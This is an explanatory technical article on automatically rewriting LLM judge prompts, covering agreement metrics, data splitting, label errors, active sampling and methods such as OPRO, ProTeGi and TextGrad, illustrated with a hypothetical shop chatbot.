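# Improving a language model's judging by repeatedly rewriting its prompt: methods, selection, overfitting and transfer

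## What a judge prompt is and how its quality is measured

A language model judge is a large language model that grades, compares or classifies text according to written instructions. Developers use judges to check the output of chatbots and other AI systems, which produce far more text than people can read. The instructions, called the judge prompt, set out the task, the criteria, the scale and the form of the verdict. If the verdicts are poor, a developer can rewrite the prompt without changing the model, and researchers now use a model to do the rewriting too. This model, the reviser, receives examples of the judge's errors, criticises the prompt and writes new versions, called candidates. The candidates whose verdicts agree best with those of human graders go on to another round. The process starts with the seed prompt, which is the baseline for measuring every gain.

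Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot. Human reviewers mark 100 of its answers pass or fail, and a judge model marks the same 100 using a one-line seed prompt, "Pass the answer if it solves the customer's problem." One answer promises a refund after the 30-day limit. The reviewers fail it, but the judge passes it because the prompt doesn't mention shop policy. Adding a sentence about policy would correct that verdict and probably others like it. Disagreements can also arise when the model misapplies a clear rule or a reviewer ticks the wrong box. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied a similar real case, comparing judges' scores for German and English e-commerce chats with averaged human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

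A prompt's wording can greatly affect such a judge. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) gave four open models either a short rubric or the longer guideline that the human annotators had used. On toxicity, the longer guideline brought all four closer to the human ratings. For Qwen 3.5 9B, agreement rose from −0.398 to 0.757 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level). Part of the improvement came from fixing basic errors in how the models used the scale. Under the short rubric, one of the other models had partly reversed the scale, and the Qwen models clustered their scores at the low end. On bias and personalisation, the longer guideline had mixed results.

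Prompt sensitivity may be smaller than reported. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Gemma-2 multiple-choice science questions in 12 phrasings. The standard deviation of its accuracy across phrasings was 0.28 under a rigid scoring rule, but 0.005 when another model judged whether each answer was right. However, these phrasings were paraphrases of one request to a model answering questions. Revising a judge prompt can also change the judging criteria, which is a larger change than a paraphrase.

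### The search for a better prompt

Write J(x; p) for the judge's verdict on answer x under prompt p, y for the human label, and g for a score that is high when the two agree. The aim is to find

p* = arg max over p of E[ g( J(x; p), y ) ]

where E is the average over all the answers the judge will meet, including those nobody has labelled. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem in this form for any system built from language models. Their general version lets both prompts and weights vary (the weights are the numbers a model acquires in training), but their method freezes the weights and changes only the prompts. They also add a budget: the search may use at most B rollouts, a rollout being one run of the prompted system on one example, together with its scoring.

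Nobody can compute that average, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample of labelled examples. In *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the practical objective as finding the prompt that maximises a metric M over a finite evaluation set. They observe that most methods use a small random subset because scoring every candidate on all the data costs too much. Their own experiments use 20 examples by default. With so few examples, a candidate can score highest by luck, so a careful search holds back some labelled examples for a final test.

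The search runs the judge, measures agreement, then tries other wording and measures again. It doesn't use gradients, which in ordinary training show how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Wording can't be adjusted in this way because there is no halfway point between, for example, "correct" and "complete". The search needs only the judge's output, so it also works on a commercial model that customers can reach only through an interface. Kleinkop and colleagues classify such methods as black-box, and those that use parameters, gradients or token probabilities as white-box. Some black-box methods call a written criticism a "gradient" by analogy, although they don't use it to calculate a derivative.

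Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights fixed, as prompt rewriting does, but the training program has to compute derivatives through the model. Janusko and colleagues tested this technique by placing 32 trainable vectors in front of the text and adjusting them by gradient descent on human ratings. The resulting vectors don't correspond to words, so a reviser could not read or criticise them.

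### Two meanings of self-refinement

The term self-refinement covers two loops that are easy to confuse. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a new one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out step t of the loop in two lines:

feedback(t) = M( x, answer(t−1); feedback prompt )

answer(t) = M( x, answer(t−1), feedback(t); refine prompt )

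The model M and both prompts stay fixed, so only the answer to x changes. The survey therefore classifies the method as test-time scaling, which means using more computation at the time a question is answered.

In the shop's case, the judge would reconsider its verdict on one refund answer. It might get that one right, but it would judge the next refund answer with the same defective prompt. Prompt optimisation instead rewrites p, and the judge uses the new text for every later verdict. Reconsidering verdicts takes extra computation on each answer for as long as the judge is in use, whereas a prompt search is run once and adds computation to later verdicts only if the new prompt is longer.

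Evidence that a model can improve its own answers is therefore not evidence that it can improve its instructions. Researchers can also mistake the effect of better instructions for self-correction if a person has written hints into the feedback prompt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used Self-Refine as a baseline and kept the feedback prompts generic, on the grounds that task-specific ones can artificially inflate performance.

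### Who judges, who revises and where the score comes from

The judge and the reviser may be the same model or different models, and the scores used to rank the candidate prompts may come from people or from a model. Results depend heavily on the combination of these choices.

The simplest arrangement uses one model as both judge and reviser, and scores the prompt against human labels. Agrawal and colleagues come close to this in one experiment, where Qwen3 8B, a small open model, both performed the tasks and optimised the prompts. The tasks included question answering, mathematics and instruction following, and were scored with reference answers or programmed checks rather than human verdicts. When the same model fills both roles, the reviser adds no knowledge that the judge lacks, so any improvement in the prompt has to come from the labelled feedback or from spelling out something the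 model could already do.

Many practical systems use a stronger model as the reviser than as the judge. The judge has to be cheap because it runs on every answer, while the reviser runs only during the search. Kleinkop and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and GPT-5.4 as the reviser. In *SPEAR*, a LinkedIn study, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o. When they used GPT-4o as the reviser too, the search failed almost completely, with zero accuracy on one logical deduction task. That result comes from single runs, and SPEAR's reviser has a harder task than most because it writes and runs its own code to analyse the errors. A weaker model might still manage plain rewriting. Even so, the failure is a reason not to treat gains from a stronger reviser as proof that a judge can improve itself.

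A search can also score prompts without human labels by using a model's verdicts, possibly those of the judge itself. *UPA* (2026), an unsupervised prompt search, has a judge model compare two responses and choose one of five decisions, from "A much better" to "B much better". Kleinkop and colleagues note that the signal in a similar method depends on the quality of the evaluating model. If the judge wrongly passes late refunds and its own verdicts supply the score, a prompt that keeps passing them does not score any lower.

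### Accuracy, mean absolute error and kappa

Accuracy is the share of answers on which judge and human label coincide. It suits pass/fail verdicts but treats all errors alike, which is a drawback on a longer scale: a judge that gives 4 where people gave 5 is as wrong as one that gives 1. Mean absolute error takes the size of the miss into account. It is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, so lower is better, and an error of 0.5 on a five-point scale means that the judge is typically half a point off. (With pass as 1 and fail as 0 it is simply one minus the accuracy.)

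Both measures flatter a judge when one label dominates. Say the reviewers pass 80 of the shop's 100 answers. A judge that passes everything has 80% accuracy and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

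The judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers on 80 of the 100 answers. Chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.8 for passes plus 0 × 0.2 for fails, which is also 0.80, so kappa is 0. A second judge passes 75 of the 80 good answers and 5 of the 20 bad ones, so it is right on 75 + 15 = 90 answers. It passes 80 answers, as the reviewers do, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

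| Judge | Good answers passed | Bad answers failed | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 50% |
| Passes 75 good and 5 bad | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90% | 0.69 | 84% |

The choice of measure affects the search as well as the final report. When TextGrad, an earlier rewriting method, was run on a LinkedIn judge, its internal accuracy was about 0.87, but Lu and colleagues measured a kappa of −0.057 for the prompt it produced. This was a single noisy run, but a search guided by accuracy is unlikely to move away from a prompt that passes nearly everything.

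Published figures show the same gap between raw and corrected agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that agreement of about 85% on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, went with a kappa near 0.48. Chance correction alone cannot explain a gap that large, because with three equally common labels (A, B or tie), chance agreement would be one third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called ties, which makes it look better.

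Kappa also has a weakness when one label is very rare. If the reviewers fail only 2 answers in 100, and the judge passes both of those and fails two others, the two sides agree on 96 answers. But chance agreement is 0.9608, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, attributes most of its negative kappas to this effect. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that chance correction is irrelevant if the labels are the truth and the aim is to pick the best judge. It recommends averaging the share of good answers passed and the share of bad answers failed. The argument is sound if its premise holds, and this average is probably the better guide for rare failures. When the labels are fallible opinions, kappa keeps one practical advantage, which is that it can be compared directly with how well two people agree.

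### What human agreement allows a score to mean

If two careful reviewers disagree on whether an answer solved the problem, no prompt can match both. Kleinkop and colleagues therefore advise comparing the judge's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other, where that figure exists. If two of the shop's reviewers reach a kappa of 0.70 with each other, a judge's kappa of 0.69 is close to the highest one could expect. If the reviewers reach 0.90, the prompt or the model still has a fault worth finding.

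A judge can score higher than the level of agreement between human annotators. For a judge that checks job locations, Lu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 between annotators, and one of their optimised prompts reached 0.76, though the average over seven runs was only 0.483. This is possible because an expert had settled the annotators' disagreements, and a settled label contains less individual error than one person's vote. Further gains above the human level are hard to interpret, because they may mean that the judge applies the policy more consistently than any single annotator, or that the prompt reproduces the habits and mistakes of the people who made the labels.

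### Known biases of judges

Some errors follow a pattern unrelated to quality. One is position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or second. It arises only when a judge compares answers, so it doesn't affect the shop's pass/fail judge. Recent models are largely free of it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of two answers and found that five language model judges from 2026 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Position bias is a greater concern with small and cheap models. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of all 21 judges, even though it also had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992), which measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it judges the same items again.

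Length bias, or verbosity bias, can favor either longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found that their judges marked padded answers down even though the prompt told them to ignore length, so an explicit instruction in the judge prompt evidently does not guarantee that a judge will avoid a bias. An emotional tone or an invented citation also swayed these judges.

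*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) observed it in judges that handle images as well as text, but in *Judging the Judges*, judges did not always favour their own model family most. If the shop's chatbot and its judge run on the same model, self-preference would lead the judge to pass too many outputs, and comparing its verdicts with the reviewers' labels would reveal this. A search that relies on the judge's own verdicts lacks that check.

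## Preparing the labelled examples

The shop's reviewers mark another 100 answers, which gives the developer 200. The developer shuffles them and puts 50 in a feedback set, 50 in a selection set and 100 in a test set.

For each answer in the feedback set, the reviser reads the customer's question, the chatbot's reply, the judge's verdict and the reviewers' label. The selection set is for choosing between candidate prompts. The judge grades its 50 answers with every candidate, but the reviser doesn't read them. Nobody uses the test set until the search is over, when the judge grades it once with the seed prompt and once with the winning prompt.

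A reviser that has read an answer can write a rule that fits only that answer, so a high score on the feedback set is weak evidence that the prompt will judge new answers well. The selection score is better evidence, but it tends to be too high because the best-scoring of many candidates has usually also been lucky. The test score avoids both problems as long as the reviser never sees the test answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) deliberately gave test examples to the reviser and reported 95.3% accuracy, compared with 73.4% when they were withheld.

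Published studies separate their examples in different ways. Mitra and Mahmud normally keep three separate sets, for example 25, 25 and 49 examples, but from the second round on they also show the reviser some selection examples, so they treat the selection score only as a tuning figure. Lu and colleagues are stricter, letting their reviser see the label and the verdict for each selection example but not its text. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 200 examples to run the search and to score the versions and choose the best, which was then tested on 1,000 more. Another 300 labelled examples went unused and could have served as a selection set. Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that judging tools rarely separate the data for tuning a judge from the data for validating it.

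Shuffling can still leave related examples in different sets. If a dozen of the shop's answers concern the same delayed shipment, a random split puts some in each set, and a rule about that shipment will appear to work on new cases. The developer can prevent this by keeping related answers in the same set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which concerns a research assistant, not a judge, used a test set of 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which the optimiser had seen. Lu and colleagues split one of their datasets by time, taking the selection examples from a batch collected two weeks after the feedback examples.

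### How large an improvement the labels can show

An accuracy measured on a sample differs from the accuracy on all answers by some random amount. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating language model scores like any other statistical estimate and reporting that uncertainty. For an accuracy p measured on n answers, the standard error is

standard error = sqrt( p(1 − p) / n )

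At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points with 50 answers, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so if a judge scores 80% on 50 answers, its true accuracy is probably between about 69% and 91%.

An improvement is the difference between two scores that both contain error. If the developer tests the seed prompt and the new prompt on different answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. Testing both on the same answers is usually better, and Arawjo recommends it because the noise they share cancels out. The difference then depends only on the answers that one prompt judges correctly and the other judges incorrectly. Mitra and Mahmud call the total number of these changes churn. When the net change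 is small, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of (share of verdicts that changed between right and wrong / number of answers).

| Labelled answers | Standard error of one accuracy | Smallest clear gain, different answers | Smallest clear gain, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

All figures are in percentage points and assume accuracy near 80%. A "clear" gain is 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold, and the last column assumes that a fifth of the answers change outcome. A prompt whose true gain equals the threshold would pass the test only about half the time. To pass 80% of the time, its true gain has to be about 1.4 times the threshold. The shop's test set can therefore reliably detect a gain of 12 or 13 points but not a gain of 5. The selection set is even less sensitive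 and can't distinguish two candidates that differ by 2 or 3 points.

The advantage of using the same answers depends on the churn, which can be high. Mitra and Mahmud found that between 6% and 35% of test examples changed outcome across nine combinations of task and model, most of which did not involve judging. The 35% came from a test of whether statements count as hearsay in US law, where 8 of 49 examples became right and 9 became wrong, so accuracy fell by only one example.

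These formulas assume that errors follow a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption for small samples. For example, they give a judge that gets 10 out of 10 right a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars below a few hundred examples. The table is good enough for deciding how many answers to label, but a final report needs a better interval. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative, and it puts the accuracy of a judge that is right on 40 of 50 answers between 67% and 89%. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the error, for samples under 100. Kappa tends to be noisier than accuracy when one label dominates. Lu and colleagues put the uncertainty at about ±0.17 for one run on some 130 imbalanced examples.

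### What ten examples can show

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tuned a judge on 20 labelled examples and checked it on 10. The judge grades the output of ChatInvent, a chemistry assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca, for completeness, relevancy, clear structure and staying within scope. The optimiser added worked examples to the prompt, eight of which remained in the final version, and left the instructions unchanged. The study therefore illustrates the problem of small samples but provides no evidence about rewriting instructions.

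The judge's mean alignment with the majority vote of five experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Alignment is 1 when the judge and the experts give the same score, 0.5 when they are half a step apart and 0 when they are at opposite ends. Ten examples with four scores each make 40 scores, so the gain amounts to a net five fewer half-step errors. The scores also aren't independent, since one confusing output can affect all four of its scores.

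The starting figure of 0.80 on the ten check questions is also oddly low. Over all 30 questions, the untuned judge differed from the experts on 16 scores, each time by one step, which is an alignment of about 0.93 if every step counts as half a point. The ten check questions may have been unusually hard, or the difference may come from the larger comparison taking a majority vote over three runs of the judge. Either way, 0.80 is not a firm baseline. The experts' majority vote also contained no negative cases for relevancy or structure, so the data could not show whether the judge would catch an irrelevant or badly organised answer.

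Ten examples can reveal an obvious fault, such as a judge that reverses the scale or returns its verdicts in the wrong format, but they are too few to confirm a gain of six points. Even a judge that makes no errors on ten random answers could be wrong on a quarter of all answers. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Granqvist and colleagues explain that the experts' time limited the size of their set. With two experts per question instead of five, the same effort would have covered about 75 questions, though with less reliable labels.

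### Several annotators and a settled label

Even a single expert isn't fully consistent. When Granqvist and colleagues repeated five questions unchanged, the experts gave the same score 82% of the time on average. They agreed less with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other criteria. On scope, one expert marked 1 of the 30 outputs below target and another marked 13. This suggests that the experts read the criterion differently, and a majority vote hides that disagreement and favours the more lenient readings.

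A small pilot can reveal such criteria before the main labelling starts. Ke and colleagues had all ten of their annotators label about 50 items from each dataset. They collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guideline. Five annotators then labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset, without seeing one another's labels. The revised guideline didn't remove all disagreement, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from about 0.39 for judging the privacy of disease information to about 0.84 for classifying billing cases.

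When annotators label an example differently, another expert can choose the final label, as for the job-location labels of Lu and colleagues, or the annotators can agree on one themselves. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two education experts who labelled the moves of maths tutors independently, then discussed each difference to reach agreement. They set aside the cases they couldn't settle and returned to them when the rules were clearer.

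*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that an ambiguous item or criterion can have several correct ratings, so a single label can mislead anyone who validates a judge against it. The two education experts attached more than one label to 6.1% of the tutors' utterances, but the evaluation counted only the first as correct. The shop should keep its reviewers' separate votes as well as the settled label. The developer can then see which of the judge's errors are on answers that the reviewers also disagreed about, and avoid asking the reviser to write rules for those answers.

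### Rare failures

The reviewers fail about one answer in five, so a random feedback set of 50 contains about 10 failures. A rare kind of failure may be missing altogether. If 2% of answers promise a late refund, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 does, and the reviser can't correct the judge's mistakes on cases that aren't in the set. The developer can search the chat logs for refunds and add some examples to the feedback set. The test set needs to stay a random sample, because extra refund cases would change the accuracy it measures. Only about 20 of its 100 answers are failures, so it gives a rough estimate of the share of bad answers the judge catches. If the judge catches 15 of the 20, the standard error of that 75% is almost 10 points.

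Using a model to label more examples is cheap but works badly for rare classes. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar, 5.5% of which are faulty. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did. But they detected only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person detected 47%. A prompt search that used such labels would select prompts that miss the same faults.

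### How wrong labels become wrong rules

The reviser can't check whether a label is correct. When the judge's verdict and the label differ, it changes the prompt to make them match. Suppose the judge correctly fails three answers that promise late refunds, but a reviewer who doesn't know the policy has passed them. The reviser may reasonably infer from these wrong labels that the judge is too strict, and add "Allow refunds after 30 days if the customer has a good reason" to the prompt.

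The search favours any instruction that raises the score, even a false one. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) gives an example from a set of logic puzzles, a task other than judging. The model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", so the optimiser wrote instructions that effectively banned that answer. The instructions were factually incorrect, but accuracy went up. The puzzles were labelled correctly, so the false rule at least led to correct answers, but when labels are wrong, a false rule can score well while leading to wrong verdicts.

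Splitting the data can protect against occasional labelling errors, but not consistent ones. If a reviewer mislabels one example by accident, a rule based on that label will probably cause errors on the selection set, and the candidate prompt will be rejected. If the reviewer misunderstands the policy, the same mistake appears in all three sets, so the false rule raises both the selection score and the test score.

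The developer can look for such mistakes by comparing the labels with the shop's written policy before the search begins. If the two contradict each other, a person has to decide which to correct. Lu and colleagues found such a contradiction in recruiter labels only when their reviser analysed the errors. Whoever rechecks the test set's labels should not know the judge's verdicts, or they will tend to correct the wrong labels that count against the judge and leave those that favour it.

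### Choosing which answers to label

A shop may have thousands of chats but only enough money to label a few hundred. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), automatic optimisers had limited success on a five-class labelling task, probably because human labels were scarce. Active sampling aims to get more from a small labelling budget by choosing the examples most useful for revising the prompt.

*Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to judge prompts. The method starts without any labels. In each round, it picks a batch of examples, people label them, and the reviser updates the prompt after comparing the labels with the judge's scores. One model serves as both judge and reviser.

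The method measures the judge's uncertainty by how much its scores vary. The judge scores each example at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and also scores five rephrasings of the text. The uncertainty U(x) of example x is the variance over temperatures plus the variance over rephrasings. For diversity, the method sorts the texts into five clusters by similarity of content and computes the entropy H of the batch, which is highest when the batch draws evenly on all the clusters. It then gives each example a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and finds the weights that

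maximise λ · Σ w(x) U(x) + (1 − λ) · H

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The weights may add up to no more than the batch size k. Further constraints guarantee a minimum from each cluster and a minimum of total uncertainty. The k examples with the highest weights go to the annotators.

Zhen and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a public set of machine-written summaries with human scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They also used Samsung's own health-coaching conversations, scored from 0 to 3 for accuracy, grounding in the user's data and safety. They used 60% of each dataset for training and 40% for testing, and set a limit of labelling half the training set over 15 rounds. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. They evaluated the judges by mean squared error, the average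 squared difference between the judge's score and the human score.

All the sampling methods reduced the error compared with the seed prompt, and active sampling had the lowest error in most rounds. It reduced the error substantially within five rounds, after about 16% of the training examples had been labelled. Random sampling and a density-based method needed 32% to 50% to reach similar accuracy. These results are averages of five runs, and the paper plots the gains but doesn't tabulate them. After the early rounds the methods' error rates converged, and in some experiments the error rose again as the prompt overfitted the labelled examples. Zhen and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after about five rounds.

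The saving in labels is plausible, but the size of the gains is less certain. There was no selection set, and the argument for stopping early is based on test-error curves, so the error reported at that point is probably somewhat too low. The example prompt for SummEval also asks for a score from 0 to 5, although the human scores start at 1, and it doesn't define the quality to be scored. Some of the early improvement may come from fixing these defects, which a careful developer would have avoided in the seed prompt. The method also needs many judge runs. With 2,000 unlabelled chats, the shop would pay for 18,000 per round just to measure uncertainty.

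Selecting examples by uncertainty also misses errors that the judge makes consistently. A judge that passes every late refund, however the text is phrased, shows no variation on those answers, and only the diversity term might bring one into the batch. Asking the judge to rate its confidence doesn't solve this. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), a judge estimated the behaviour of weighted dice. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it had a weak hint, though its error was about the same. Lail also compared rules for choosing which items to label further, using sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. A rule that separated the judge's lack of knowledge from real human disagreement removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for a rule based on total uncertainty. But choosing the items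 with the fewest labels removed 14.3, a difference too small to justify the more complex method.

Disagreement between different models is another signal. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 tutor utterances using an early version of the experts' rules. The experts then labelled and explained 120 cases on which the models disagreed, which took each expert just under three hours, and a model rewrote the rules from their explanations. Accuracy on 4,032 other utterances rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. When the model revised the rules from the disagreements alone, accuracy was 53.1%, so in this project the gain depended on the experts' input. The study didn't include a comparison with 120 random cases, so it's unknown how much the choice of cases contributed. The experts had worked on the project for six months by then, and their explanations probably drew on that experience.

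Both kinds of sampling suit the feedback set but not the selection or test sets. Answers that are difficult for the judge are not typical, and its accuracy on them would be lower than in use. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that an evaluation can concentrate human ratings where the model's ratings are least predictable, but the calculation then has to account for the uneven sampling. It is simpler for the shop to choose the 50 feedback answers actively and draw the other 150 at random.

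## Having a model criticise and rewrite the prompt

With the examples labelled, the developer can run the first round. The judge grades the 50 answers in the feedback set with the seed prompt and agrees with the reviewers on 38 of them. A program collects the 12 errors and sends them to the reviser with the prompt that produced them. It asks the reviser what is wrong with the prompt, then asks for a new prompt without that fault. One of the 12 errors is a late refund:

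| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | Pass the answer if it solves the customer's problem. |
| Misjudged answer | A customer bought a kettle 41 days ago and wants the money back. The chatbot approves a full refund. |
| Verdict and label | The judge passed the answer. The reviewers failed it. |
| Critique | The prompt asks only whether the customer gets what they want, and not whether shop policy allows it. |
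| Rewrite as a general rule | Pass the answer if it solves the customer's problem and promises nothing that shop policy forbids. Refunds end 30 days after purchase. |
| Rewrite as a patch | Pass the answer if it solves the customer's problem. Fail it if it approves a refund for a kettle bought 41 days ago. |

Both rewrites correct this verdict. If another reply approves a refund for a toaster after 35 days, the judge fails it under the general rule but passes it under the patch. A feedback set with only one late refund can't show that difference, so the developer has to compare the two rewrites on other answers.

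The reviser can state the 30-day limit only if someone has supplied it, for example by attaching the shop's policy. A reviser that gets only the label "fail" has to guess the reason, and might conclude that the chatbot may never approve refunds or that its reply was too short.

A real round produces many candidates. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ProTeGi, in which the reviser receives errors in groups of four and gives four reasons for each group. A second request turns each reason into a rewrite of the prompt, and a third produces two paraphrases of each rewrite. The shop's 12 errors would yield 12 reasons, which would lead to 12 rewrites and 24 paraphrases, or 36 candidates. Scoring all of them would take many model calls, so ProTeGi scores only eight, chosen at random.

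### From demonstrations to written critiques

Earlier methods gave the reviser less information. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks which instruction would produce them. The model gets no existing prompt and no errors. APE scores the proposed instructions and can then ask for paraphrases of the best ones. Rounds of paraphrasing improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so APE leaves paraphrasing out by default. With five example pairs per task, APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 small language tasks tested.

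OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds a history of earlier prompts, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. The reviser receives this list with a few example problems and writes new prompts meant to score higher. In a sample input from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of small models as revisers, the list runs from "The solution to this involves", which scored 37, to "Let's solve the problem", which scored 72. The reviser gets no explanation of why one phrase did better, and it doesn't have to explain its own choice.

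The best-known prompt found by OPRO was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step." A longer step-by-step prompt from APE scored only 58.8%. Searching by score alone was worthwhile because prompts with nearly the same meaning scored so differently. But a judge prompt is often missing a criterion, and a list of scores does little to show which one.

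ProTeGi introduced the written critique. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) prints OPRO's request to the reviser beside that of PE2, a later critique method. OPRO's request is to analyse the earlier prompts and their scores, while PE2's is to compare wrong predictions with the right answers and give a reason for the failure.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on detecting jailbreaks (attempts to break an AI system's rules), hate speech, false political statements and sarcasm in Arabic tweets. All four are yes/no judging tasks in the sense used here, so the results apply to judge prompts more directly than most. ProTeGi improved F1, which combines precision and the share of true cases found, by 15.3% on average over the seed prompt. But it was only 3.9% ahead of a search that paraphrased the prompt without critique and tried the same number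 of candidates. In a larger run with 12 repetitions and a small scoring budget, its lead in accuracy over paraphrasing was 5 percentage points on jailbreaks, 2 on false statements and 1 on each of the others. Most of the gain over the seed prompt therefore came from trying many wordings and keeping the best.

A judge can also work in several steps. The shop's might use one model call to list the promises in a reply and a second call to decide whether policy allows them. A wrong verdict can then come from either prompt. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, handle this by passing criticism backwards through the system. For a single prompt, with M as the reviser, the steps are

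criticism of verdict = M( verdict, evaluation )

criticism of prompt = M( prompt, verdict, criticism of verdict )

new prompt = M( prompt, criticism of prompt )

A longer chain repeats the middle line for each link. In the shop's case, the evaluation is that the refund answer should have failed. The criticism of the decision might be that the list of promises gave no purchase date, and the criticism of the first prompt would be that it doesn't ask for dates. If several later steps use the same text, TextGrad gathers the criticism from all of them.

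In the paper's prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticised prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. After 12 rounds of three examples each, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words and from 72.9% to 81.1% on the school maths problems. None of these is a judging task. Each task also used a single prompt, so the results don't test whether passing criticism through several steps works. Part of the gain may also come from using a stronger model to revise the prompts.

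### Why a textual gradient is only an analogy

Pryzant and colleagues call the critique a gradient and the rewrite a step of gradient descent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the same terms and describe them as a metaphor. In ordinary training, a program updates each weight θ by the rule

θ(new) = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

where L is the error and α is the size of the step. The derivative ∂L/∂θ is a number that gives the rate at which the error changes with the weight, so a small enough step against it lowers the error. A critique such as "the prompt ignores shop policy" has no magnitude and offers no such guarantee. It is a model's opinion about what went wrong, and a rewrite that follows it can make the judge worse. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, whereas TextGrad copies one critique into the request for the next.

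The analogy is also a poor guide to how rewriting behaves. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* reports experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both reviser and task model, on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. Training a neural network on wrong answers should ruin it, but putting wrong answers in the reviser's input caused no significant loss in any of 24 comparisons. Half of these comparisons had only five runs per condition, too few to reliably detect even fairly large losses. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after 100 rounds of rewriting as after ten. Asking for a rewrite in one request worked about as well as using the chain of three requests, except in one comparison on the logic puzzles.

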